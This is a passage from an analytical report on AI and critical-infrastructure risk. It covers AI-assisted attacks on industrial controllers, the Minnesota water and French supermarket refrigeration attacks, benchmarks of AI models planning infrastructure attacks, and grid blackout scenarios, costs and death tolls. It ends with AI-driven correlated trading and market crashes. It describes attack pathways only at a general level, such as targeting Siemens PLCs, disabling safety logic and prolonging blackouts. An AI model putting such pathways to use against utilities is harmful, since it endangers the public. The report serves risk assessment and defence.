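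Dragos concluded that AI had made the attacker faster and the industrial equipment more visible, but had contributed no new industrial technique. Claude identified the gateway within hours of entering the office network, which would normally take a person much longer. Dragos also said it had not seen AI autonomously compromise and disrupt infrastructure in any incident it had investigated. The company sells network monitoring and advises plants to do more of it, but the rest of its assessment is sober, so commercial interest probably had little influence. The assessment's main limitation is that it covers last winter's models.

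AI could add a good deal of risk even without new attack techniques, by helping intruders notice industrial systems they would otherwise miss. A thief looking for personal records may pass a server that connects to a waterworks without recognizing it. If the thief's software identifies the server and suggests a way in, some people who would never have attacked a waterworks may try.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

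On August 19, 2026, the NSA, FBI, DOE, EPA and CISA (the federal agency responsible for infrastructure security) issued a joint warning about attacks on industrial controllers, according to WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), a notice to water utilities. The agencies' *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to write scripts that target a widely used family of Siemens controllers in the United States. The scripts are disguised as ordinary monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory and program. The attackers look for controllers that are reachable from the internet and have outdated software or weak passwords.

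The agencies call this an active threat, but the activity they describe is reconnaissance and preparation. They think the attackers are probably testing their tools and studying American plants in order to disrupt them later. The agencies name no attacker and report no damaged plant. They say the scripts have written data to controllers as well as reading it, possibly as a test or to prepare for a later attack. Writing data is more serious than scanning, though in PLCBench almost half of the runs that changed a relevant value had no lasting physical effect.

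The list of targeted equipment also includes Siemens safety controllers. If a plant puts its ordinary and safety controllers on the same network, an intruder who reaches that network may be able to tamper with both.

The agencies also say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write working attack scripts. This is plausible for simple scripts against poorly protected controllers, since every PLCBench run on a Siemens model from the advisory's list read data from it. A harder attack still needed expert help. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt a known attack from one controller to another, and had to steer it back from several false leads. The work took eight and a half hours and cost $536, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*.

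TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that the researchers permanently disabled the controller when they tried to extend the attack. Clumsy attackers can therefore cause physical disruption by accident. Someone who only wanted to spy on a plant could destroy the device that runs its pumps. An unskilled person with an AI assistant seems especially likely to make that mistake.

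### Water systems and supermarket refrigerators

Two of the most widespread attacks on physical equipment in 2026 have no publicly known connection to AI. On July 26 and 27, attackers hit operational technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). Plymouth lost communication with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, and the attack affected automated controls in South St. Paul and Maple Plain. Staff in all three cities kept services going by running equipment manually. Braham's treatment plant went offline for nearly two hours but was not physically damaged, according to WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack*, which dates that outage to July 13.

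*Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states* (Shea, 2026) reported that the attackers also hit systems in six other states. American intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible, according to *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but Minnesota officials had not yet named a culprit.

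Four days before the Minnesota attacks, US agencies expanded a warning about Iranian-affiliated attackers tampering with controllers across the country. Officials have not publicly linked the two campaigns. The Hacker News reports that in the Iranian-affiliated campaign, investigators saw attackers falsify the data on operators' screens and disable alarm and shutdown logic. This is more worrying than a two-hour outage because it removes the safeguards that would keep a later fault small.

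As of October, nobody had publicly attributed any of the recent attacks on American water utilities to AI, according to Help Net Security. The attackers may still have used it, since a script written by AI can look much like any other. Investigators know a lot about the role of AI in the Monterrey attack because they recovered the attacker's files, which rarely happens.

The attack on European supermarkets began on the night of October 11. Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack* reports that attackers took over refrigeration controllers and triggered the automatic defrost cycle, which raised temperatures to 50°C in many stores and, by one account, to 80°C in one. Some stores caught fire. ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* describes a stockroom where the heat set off the sprinklers and nobody noticed until a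 delivery driver found it flooded five hours later.

France's economy minister counted about 700 affected sites, according to Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*. The Free Press Journal's *Hackers Turn Hundreds Of French Supermarket Fridges Into Ovens* quotes an analyst who said the attack also reached Spain, Portugal, Poland, Germany and Belgium. The head of the Intermarché chain put the cost at tens of millions of euros in a single day. There is no industry-wide total yet, but losses so far appear to be well below the $1 billion threshold in the Californian and New York laws.

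None of these reports mentions AI, and the attackers probably didn't need it. Many of the controllers were old models from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss that no longer received security updates. An engineer at the French security firm Synacktiv told reporters that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this". The attack spread so widely because of common-mode failure. Hundreds of stores relied on a few types of remotely accessible controller, so a method that worked in one store was likely to work in many others.

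### Engineering knowledge as the scarce ingredient

Cyberattacks with physical effects remain rare. The security company Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. A common explanation is that many people can break into computers but few of them also understand industrial machinery. If so, AI could remove an important limit on these attacks by supplying that knowledge.

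Help Net Security makes this argument with cases from *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly review by Kaspersky ICS CERT, the Russian security company's industrial team. In the most clearly successful attack in the review, the attacker sabotaged a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer by changing the valve settings so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors. The attacker also locked the operators out of the central controller. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. Profero, the security firm that handled the incident, attributed it to a group directed by the Iranian state.

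The review also describes ZionSiphon, malicious software meant to sabotage Israeli water treatment and desalination plants by raising chlorine levels and water pressure. It never did so, because an error in the code that checked whether it was in Israel made it delete itself. Much of its code for communicating with industrial equipment was also unfinished.

A third case, fast16, dates from 2005. It secretly altered the results of engineering simulations, including calculations about the conditions for a nuclear explosion. Its makers evidently understood weapons physics well enough to distort the results without making them look wrong.

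The Israeli food plant and fast16 support the argument well, but ZionSiphon is weaker evidence than it seems. The immediate cause of its failure was an ordinary programming error, not ignorance of water treatment. AI coding tools could probably have found the error, so AI might make such attackers more dangerous without teaching them any engineering.

The Israeli and French attackers both sabotaged refrigeration. The Israeli attackers needed detailed knowledge to wreck the machinery at one plant, but the French attackers spoiled food at hundreds of stores by using a built-in defrost function. Engineering knowledge seems to matter most for destroying equipment that takes a long time to replace, and much less when a normal function can do harm and many sites share the same weak controllers.

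Many attackers may also have no motive to cause physical damage. An analyst told TechTarget that criminal gangs mostly want money. This could partly explain why there have been few physical attacks. If so, an AI model that explained refrigeration to every gang would make less difference than the argument suggests. But it would still matter for states and political groups that already want to cause damage. Dragos has found that several groups are now studying how particular plants control their processes.

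Frenos, another cybersecurity company, tested whether AI models could plan attacks on simulated water, power and other industrial systems. It gave ten models a description of the target, an initial point of access, a list of possible actions and a goal. Each model had to put the actions into a sequence, and Frenos checked whether that sequence would reach the goal. The best three, all frontier models, succeeded in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of attempts, according to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*. The other three frontier models succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9%. The best non-American open-weight model reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%.

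Frenos did not test whether a model could find a real plant, break into it or carry out the plan. Some plans also left out essential steps or assumed access the attacker did not have, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Frenos is a vendor that benefits from demand for industrial security. It has not named the models, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test or find out why three frontier models did so much worse than the other three. The weaker three may have been less capable or may have refused more often.

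The test is also weaker evidence of engineering knowledge than its headline figure suggests, because Frenos did part of the engineering for the models by giving them a list of possible actions. The difficult part of the Israeli attack was knowing that certain valve positions would destroy a compressor, and a planner who can choose from a list of relevant actions needs less of that knowledge. PLCBench is better evidence on this point because its agents had to discover for themselves which values affected the process.

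Engineering knowledge still seems to limit the most destructive attacks, but less than it did a year ago. Kaspersky expects AI to close much of attackers' gap in this knowledge, partly because public models accumulate engineering knowledge as industrial companies use them to solve their own problems. An attacker would still need details of the specific plant, such as its wiring and safety limits, which a general model is unlikely to contain. In one PLCBench comparison, agents' success rate after a relevant change rose from 44% to 64% when they were given more information about the process. Plant owners therefore have good reason to guard their engineering drawings and process data.

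Some barriers work no matter how much the attacker knows. In March 2026, ransomware hit the control system of the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, and staff ran the plant by hand for about 16 hours while they prepared a replacement server. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) describes this case and an attack on a Swedish heat and power plant that failed because of the plant's built-in protection.

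### AI that runs or advises a plant

AI that a plant's owner installed can also damage the plant. Factories and utilities have used machine learning for years, for example to predict when a pump will fail. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published guidance on such systems with agencies from five other countries. The guidance divides a plant into levels, from sensors and valves at the bottom, through controllers and operators' screens, to the office network at the top. Plants mostly use predictive models at the lower levels and language models in the office, though manufacturers increasingly build AI into industrial devices.

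The simplest danger is a wrong output. A language model that advises operators may invent a plausible pressure reading or misstate a procedure, and an operator who trusts it may open the wrong valve. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant. An AI system that adjusts the controls directly is even riskier, because an error can grow before anyone notices it.

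An AI model can also become inaccurate when conditions at the plant change. Suppose a waterworks trains a model on river water data to set its chlorine dose, and a drought then forces the waterworks to switch to a well. The well water has different chemistry, but the model continues to calculate doses for river water with high confidence. The agencies call this model drift. It can be hard to detect because no component has failed, and staff may see nothing unusual until they test the water independently.

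Models that only raise alarms can also do harm. A model that checks a plant once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it will raise about 525 false alarms. If the plant has five real faults that year and the model catches all of them, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Operators who have investigated hundreds of false alarms may well ignore a real one. The agencies therefore advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, because a model can be 99.9% accurate on normal readings and still be useless.

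The agencies ask owners to consider first whether a simpler, established technology would do the job. If owners choose AI, they should test it away from the working plant and set limits beyond which control returns to ordinary automation or to a person. The plant should send data to the AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back in, because an attacker could use the connection too. Owners should also insist that suppliers disclose any AI in their products and let customers switch it off.

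The last request could matter a great deal if many plants buy the same product, because one faulty update could affect them all at once. This pathway is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. The agencies mostly reason from the known weaknesses of AI, and their worked example, a model that predicts failures in an industrial generator, is fictional.

The agencies also want a human in the loop, with a person reviewing important actions before the system takes them. This is sensible, but the review can easily become a formality. An operator who has approved a thousand good recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely, and may not have enough time if the system makes one every minute. The review is much more useful if the operator has separate information, so the agencies recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and even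 against what they can see and hear.

Staff who rely on AI can also lose the skill to run a plant without it. The agencies recommend continued training in manual operation, but their guidance is voluntary and the training costs money. Many owners will buy AI partly to save on labour, so they may be reluctant to pay people to practise work that the AI normally does. Yet manual operation kept the water running in Minot and in several of the Minnesota cities, and a plant whose staff can no longer run it by hand is more exposed to attackers and to errors in its own AI.

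## What a catastrophic attack on a power grid would take

A power grid carries electricity from power stations to homes and businesses. High-voltage transmission lines move the power over long distances, substations lower the voltage, and distribution lines take it to buildings. The American grid has about 3,300 utilities and 55,000 substations, according to Knake's 2017 memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*. Waterworks, hospitals, banks and factories all depend on the grid, so a successful attack on it could do more damage than an attack on any one of them.

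Hackers have caused blackouts in Ukraine, but only for a few hours at a time. A catastrophe would require a blackout that covered a much larger area and lasted for days or weeks. Accidents have shown that a very large area can lose power within seconds, but keeping the power off for a week is much harder.

### How a grid stays in balance

Grids store very little electricity, so at every moment power stations must generate almost exactly as much as customers use. Operators forecast demand from minutes to days ahead and schedule spare generation in case the forecasts are wrong, as CSIS's *AI for the Grid* explains. They can see how well supply matches demand from the grid's frequency, which is the number of times the alternating current cycles each second. The frequency is normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. Large generators spin in step with it, and if one power station fails,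 the extra load slows the remaining generators and the frequency falls.

How fast the frequency falls depends on how much power is missing and how much energy the spinning machines hold. If they hold enough to supply the whole load for *H* seconds, and a fraction *x* of the generation disappears, the frequency initially falls by *f* × *x* / 2*H* hertz per second, where *f* is the normal frequency. If *H* is 5 and a tenth of the generation disappears, the frequency of a 60-hertz grid initially falls by 0.6 hertz per second. No person can react to that in time, so the first defences are automatic. Other generators raise their output, and if the frequency still drops below a set limit, relays disconnect some customers so that the rest keep their power.

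A grid can also fail through overload. When a busy transmission line goes out of service, its power immediately shifts to other lines. If one of these is already near its limit, a protective relay disconnects it before it overheats, and the remaining lines have to carry even more. Disconnecting lines prevents expensive damage but can spread the blackout.

### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power without any attack. The grid operator Red Eléctrica ruled out a cyberattack the next day, according to *Blackout in Spain*. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, found that several weaknesses in voltage control combined to start a cascade of failures.

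ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives a timeline of the cascade. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts (MW) disconnected in Granada. Another 727 MW followed in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across five provinces a second after that. Many of these generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and caused more generators to disconnect. By 12:33:21, Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

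Relays automatically cut off customers, but this defence is meant for a shortage of power. It could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, because cutting off customers reduces the power that lines carry, which tends to raise the voltage further.

The first three losses came to about 2,000 MW, or 8% of the 25,638 MW of demand that Spain lost, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. A loss this small could bring down the whole grid partly because Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, compared with 420 in Portugal. The higher limit left little margin before generators disconnected. Many solar and wind plants also didn't respond to changes in voltage. Staff had to manually switch on the equipment that lowers the voltage, and about 42% of it was still disconnected at 12:32.

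If a grid was already in trouble, an attacker might therefore need to disable only a small part of it. But an attacker could not count on finding it in that state, and even a complete collapse may not last long.

### Why a restart takes time

Most power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can start. After a total blackout, operators rely on neighbouring grids or on the few stations capable of a black start, which means starting without outside power. They use the first station to energise a line and start a second station, then reconnect customers in small blocks, because each block disturbs the balance between supply and demand. They also have to match the frequencies of two restored areas before joining them. If they hurry, they can cause another blackout.

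Spain had restored 55% of its supply by 22:55, a little over ten hours after the collapse, and about 99% of demand by seven the next morning. This was quick for an entire country, although ENTSO-E's panel recommended improvements to black-start capability, testing and communication. Spain could recover this quickly because its equipment was still intact. Large transformers and generators are often custom-built and take months to replace, so if a grid lost many of them, its operators might have to ration power long after restarting it.

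### The 100-billion-dollar scenario

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that an AI-enabled attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage. That is 700 million person-days without power, at about $143 of damage each.

GovAI describes a scenario in which 100 million people lose power for a week as four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. The Ukrainian blackout of December 23, 2015 shows roughly where that figure comes from. Hackers linked to Russia broke into three distribution companies and switched off 30 substations, and about 230,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. If all of them had lost it for six hours, the total would have been 1.38 million customer-hours. GovAI's scenario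 amounts to 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much.

A customer, however, is one connection, which often serves a whole household. With 2.5 people per connection, the ratio is about 5,000 if everyone lost power for six hours and 29,000 if everyone lost it for one hour. Both figures round to four orders of magnitude.

The Iberian blackout, in which the Spanish and Portuguese grids failed completely, left about 55 million people without power for around ten hours, or 550 million person-hours. GovAI's scenario is about 30 times as large.

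GovAI considers two ways an attacker could cause so much disruption. The first is to physically damage critical equipment, so that the grid could not fully recover until engineers repaired or replaced it. The second is to trigger a cascading blackout and then prolong it by preventing or delaying the restart.

There is some evidence that the first is possible, but it is thin. In a 2007 test, US government engineers wrecked a generator with commands to its circuit breaker, but they had switched off its protective equipment. In 2016 hackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour and also tried to disable protective relays, apparently to damage equipment when staff restored the supply. That step failed because of errors in their code. AI tools might have caught those errors, as with the ZionSiphon malware.

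To sustain a blackout, an attacker has to stop staff from restoring power by hand. Knake cites a finding that manual operation greatly limited the effects of the 2015 attack in Ukraine. He adds that most experts expected it to be difficult to switch the American grid to manual operation, because the grid is more complex and some newer equipment may not allow it. He therefore suggests that utilities keep manual controls and practise using them every year, which might be the most valuable preparation they could make.

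### Coordination across many targets

GovAI found no single technical obstacle that AI would have to remove before either kind of attack became possible. Attackers seem to be limited mainly by their capacity to combine many skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. They would need people or AI agents who can break into networks, understand each site's equipment, remain hidden and then act at the right time. If a model excelled at only one of these tasks, they would still need people or other agents for the rest.

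AI agents can clearly help attackers hit many targets. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168, so 500 similar runs would cost $84,000, which many criminal groups could afford. Attackers have already reached hundreds of sites at once in the attack on French supermarkets, but they could use much the same method in every store. Power stations and substations have more varied equipment and better protection, so a method that works at one is less likely to work at the next. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* makes a similar point and reports a warning from Andreas Stuhlmüller, the head of the AI company Elicit, that such attacks could plausibly happen within a year.

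Small solar and wind plants may be an exception. Knake expected them to make the grid more resilient because an attacker would have to disable more sites for the same effect, but that holds only if the sites don't share a weakness. *GRID-MRI* (2026) simulates attacks modelled on a December 2025 attack on Polish energy infrastructure. In one scenario, an attacker manipulates a single 190 MW solar plant. In another, the attacker cuts off six plants, removing 1,115 MW. In a third, an attacker with unlimited resources disconnects all nine plants, removing 1,540 MW. A much weaker attacker might be able to disconnect all nine if they used the same vulnerable controllers.

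Attacking more targets also raises the chance of discovery. Suppose attackers hide in 100 utilities for several months, and each utility has an independent 2% chance of finding them. The chance that none does is 0.98^100, or about 13%. A single discovery could ruin the plan, but only if the utility that finds the attackers warns the others. Knake reported that information sharing in the American electricity sector was weak, so faster warnings may be one of the cheaper defenses.

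### What a long blackout would cost

*Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a similar attack in more detail. In its scenario, attackers hide malicious software in the control rooms of American power stations. They infect more than 100 sites, but protective relays make the attack impossible at 57% of the control rooms. On a July day, the software damages 50 generators, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC lose power.

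In the mildest version, about half of the affected area has power again within three days, but parts of New York City wait for up to two weeks. The damaged generators take months to repair, but the restart is delayed more by utilities that hesitate to reconnect undamaged ones until engineers know what destroyed the others. An attacker could therefore prolong a blackout by destroying a modest number of generators in a way that engineers didn't immediately understand.

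| Version | Time until 90% have power | Average outage | Direct losses | Direct loss per person per day | Lost GDP over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest, 50 generators damaged | 2 weeks | 3.78 days | $60.9 billion | $173 | $243 billion |
| Middle, 50 generators damaged | 3 weeks | 8.08 days | $130.2 billion | $173 | $544 billion |
| Extreme, 100 generators damaged | 4 weeks | 13.83 days | $222.8 billion | $173 | $1,024 billion |

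The daily figure is the direct loss divided by 93 million people and by the average length of the outage in days. At $173 in 2015 dollars, it is fairly close to GovAI's $143. The headline costs of $243 billion to more than $1 trillion are much higher mainly because they measure lost GDP over five years, including losses to suppliers and customers outside the blackout and the effects of firms moving elsewhere and investors losing confidence. The longer versions also involve more days without power than GovAI's scenario.

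These indirect losses grow faster than the blackout itself, from about $690 per person per day in the mildest version to $800 in the extreme one. Some of that growth comes from the modellers' assumption that market confidence would fall by 5%, 10% and 20% in the three versions. By the same measure, GovAI's week-long blackout would cost around $500 billion. That would meet OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions", although GovAI's own figure of $100 billion would not.

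The Northeast blackout of 2003 cost less. Knake puts the total at $4 billion to $10 billion, with 50 million people without power for four days, or $20 to $50 per person per day. The true daily cost was higher because many people regained power much sooner, and prices have since risen. Even so, the comparison gives some reason to think the modelled losses may be too large.

Lloyd's called its scenario improbable but judged it within the one-in-200-year level of risk that insurers must be able to survive. The experts who made that judgement had never seen such an attack, so it can't support a precise probability. They also made it before AI agents could carry out complete intrusions on simulated networks.

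### States that could attack but have not

Some governments may already be able to cause a blackout of this size. In 2014 the director of the US National Security Agency told Congress that China and a few other countries could probably shut down the American grid. GovAI also thinks that the most capable states may already have the capacity, but that the risk of retaliation or escalation strongly discourages them from using it outside an active conflict.

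Retaliation is a credible threat because a state that attacked the grid could not expect to remain anonymous. Knake thought the US government would be confident within weeks about who was responsible, and would probably respond with traditional military action. The damage would also be hard to control, since failures of health and safety systems could kill far more people than the attacker intended.

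GovAI therefore considers it unclear how much AI would increase the risk from these states. An easier attack might tempt a government that thought it could hide its role. But better tools do little to sway a government that already has the ability to attack and holds back for fear of war. Deterrence would be much weaker once a war had begun, and AI could then make an attack faster or more reliable.

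GovAI argues that an AI system capable of helping people with few skills carry out a $100 billion grid attack would probably create more serious risks in other areas. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is Assisting Cyberattacks* appears to give a stronger warning about infrastructure itself, saying that AI able to attack it from start to finish could be a new "superweapon". These positions are compatible, because both imply that such a system would be extremely dangerous. In GovAI's view, developers would probably have reason to restrict it before anyone showed that it could bring down a grid.

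This argument is less reassuring about states in the middle, which may have the motive and some skilled hackers, but too few to attack hundreds of targets. Knake thought Iran could acquire the ability to attack the grid, and American intelligence agencies suspect Iran of the attacks on Minnesota's waterworks. Since coordination is the main constraint, AI agents that could replace a large team might help such a state more than they would help China or an amateur.

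### The case for watching smaller attacks

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at it. A developer that waited for evidence that its model could enable such an attack could ignore a great deal of danger from smaller attacks. GovAI considers $10 billion attacks qualitatively easier and suggests that they may be more useful thresholds.

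At $143 per person per day, a blackout would cost $10 billion if it left 10 million people without power for a week or 70 million for a day. A one-day blackout may require no lasting damage to equipment, since a normal restart after a total collapse can take most of a day. At the same rate, the Iberian blackout would have cost about $3.3 billion, so an attacker would need to cause roughly three times as much disruption to reach $10 billion. No cyberattack on a grid has caused losses that large, but the 2017 worm NotPetya did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

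A lower threshold would also be easier to test. A developer could measure whether a model can coordinate intrusions at ten simulated utilities, but realistic tests with hundreds would be very expensive. GovAI still considers the larger scenario useful for understanding the wider range of cyber risks to infrastructure.

### How many people a blackout kills

Officials reported eight deaths from the Iberian blackout, seven of them in Spain. Four had causes such as carbon monoxide from generators and fires started by candles. Such counts miss most indirect deaths, so researchers compare total deaths with the number they would normally expect.

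*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half. The paper found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. The weekly result in Spain may be because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, but noise in the weekly figures could also hide a real increase. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated a similar 147 excess deaths in Spain, or 4.2% more deaths than expected, but its interval included zero.

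The blackout of August 2003 was deadlier for its size than the one in Spain and Portugal. New York City had about 90 excess deaths, an increase of 28%, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. Heat may have contributed, whereas the weather in Spain and Portugal was mild. Some people also had to climb stairs because lifts weren't working, which may have contributed too.

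These percentages allow a rough estimate of the deaths in GovAI's scenario. About 17,000 of every 100 million Americans die in a normal week, so a 4.2% increase would mean about 700 additional deaths, and a 28% increase nearly 5,000. Either would far exceed the 50 deaths in the state laws, and the higher one could meet OpenAI's threshold of thousands. The toll could be higher still, because both percentages come from short blackouts. In a weeklong blackout, hospitals could run out of generator fuel and water systems could fail in many cities.

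Claims of mass death are about a far larger blackout than the one in GovAI's scenario. In 2017, leaders of a former US congressional commission on electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that can damage electrical equipment over a wide area, told Congress that a year-long nationwide blackout could kill up to nine in ten Americans. Such a blackout would involve well over 150 times as many person-days without power. The leaders also assumed that neither repairs nor outside help would restore enough food and water for a whole year, and no measured blackout comes close to testing their claim.

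Knake rejected predictions of societal collapse after a cyberattack because he expected most areas to have power again within days. Lloyd's scenario includes looting and growing unrest. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) doubts such fears, citing how people behave after hurricanes, which often cause long blackouts. Hurricanes are an imperfect comparison because people can see them coming and help can arrive from outside, but they are better evidence than a scenario with no precedent.

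### AI's own demand for electricity

AI's electricity use could also disrupt a grid by accident. A large data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts, and thousands of its processors may start or stop a task at once. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) lists these large, changing loads among the emerging challenges for grid security.

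Data centres can also disconnect from the grid suddenly. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused brief dips in voltage, and data centres drawing about 1,500 MW switched to backup power at nearly the same time. Power stations were then generating more than customers used, so frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets the grid's reliability standards, reviewed the incident in January 2025.

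Nobody lost power, because 1,500 MW is a tiny share of the supply on the eastern United States grid. But the incident is a clear example of common-mode failure, because the data centres' protective systems reacted to the same dips in much the same way, and each may have been working exactly as its owner wanted. The danger grows as more data centres with similar settings are built in one area, especially if the voltage there is already high, as it was in Spain.

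An attacker might try to cause such a swing, but this is difficult. *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (2026) studied a small local grid and found that hostile requests to an AI service could raise the data centre's power demand but could not reliably destabilise the grid on their own.

Expanding the grid to power AI data centres also gives adversaries a growing "surface of attack", according to a senior US energy official quoted in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026). But utilities can make new substations and power plants harder to attack by building in manual controls and separate networks, which is far cheaper than adding them later. Grid operators can also require new data centres to stay connected through brief dips in voltage and to change their load gradually.

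## How AI could destabilise financial markets and banks

Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lend most of the money for years. Markets let investors buy and sell shares, bonds and other assets at prices that change by the second. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of this system disrupts the whole system and then the wider economy, as it did in 2008.

Software can do harm in finance without controlling any physical equipment, because an order to sell shares or transfer money takes effect once another computer accepts it. AI trading systems could all sell the same assets at once. Fast withdrawals, a failed supplier or a cyberattack could stop banks and payment systems from working. Investors could also lose a great deal of money on AI companies, but those losses would result from the prices people paid for the companies rather than from anything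 an AI system did.

Finance already uses a lot of AI, though unevenly. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions, describes current use in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Large asset managers and firms that trade by computer model adopted machine learning early. Banks use AI widely to detect fraud and process documents but are more cautious about letting it make core financial decisions.

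### Orders that move together

Suppose *N* traders each place an order of random size, positive for buying and negative for selling, with an average of zero and a variance of *s*². If the correlation between any two orders is *r*, the variance of the total is *N s*² (1 + (*N* − 1) *r*). The traders' individual variances contribute *N s*², and each of the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs adds 2*r s*².

With 100 traders and *s* = 1, the standard deviation of the total is 10 if the orders are independent, because most purchases and sales cancel out. If *r* is 0.5, it is about 71. If the total follows a bell curve, the chance that sales exceed purchases by more than 50 is about one in 3.5 million when orders are independent and almost one in four when *r* is 0.5. A correlation of only 0.05 raises the standard deviation to 24. The difference grows with the number of traders. With 10,000 traders, the standard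 deviation is 100 if orders are independent and about 2,240 if *r* is 0.05.

In a standard model of trading, the price moves in proportion to the difference between purchases and sales, so an imbalance seven times as large moves the price seven times as far. In real markets, prices can fall further than the model predicts, because buyers often withdraw when prices are falling quickly.

AI could raise *r* if many firms use the same models or data. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, list this uniformity among the main ways AI could make finance more fragile. They also point out that the problem is old, since risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks and four suppliers have more than half of the market for risk management software. AI would therefore add to a correlation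 that is already well above zero.

### Margin calls and forced sales

A fall in prices becomes much more dangerous when investors have borrowed to buy. Suppose a fund holds $500 million of shares, bought with $100 million of its own money and $400 million of loans. If the shares fall by 5%, to $475 million, the fund's own money shrinks to $75 million. Its lender makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or a smaller loan. To return to its original ratio of five dollars of shares for each dollar of its own, the fund must sell $100 million of shares, or 21% of what it owns.

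These sales push prices down further and can trigger margin calls at other funds, including those uninvolved in the first sale. The arithmetic of cascades from the first section applies here. If each 1% fall forces sales that lower prices by another 0.5%, an initial fall of 5% ends at about 10%. If those sales lower prices by 0.9% instead, the total fall is near 50%. The outcome depends heavily on how much investors have borrowed, which a regulator can limit without knowing anything about AI.

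### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the event in a joint report. At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

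High-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then sold them back and forth to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites research that found these firms did not trigger the crash but did amplify it.

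The contract lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The exchange's computers then paused trading in it for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return, and the price began to recover. But the pause did not cover individual shares, which trade on other exchanges. Many firms had stopped their automated trading in those shares, so some sell orders met only token bids of a cent. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. There was no market-wide halt because that required the Dow Jones index to fall by at least 10%, and it fell by about 9%.

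A software error nearly destroyed the trading firm Knight Capital on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of its eight order-routing servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million. Trading halts did little to help because they were triggered by large, sudden moves in a single stock, and Knight's erroneous trades were spread over many. A limit on the firm's own total position would have stopped the trading much sooner.

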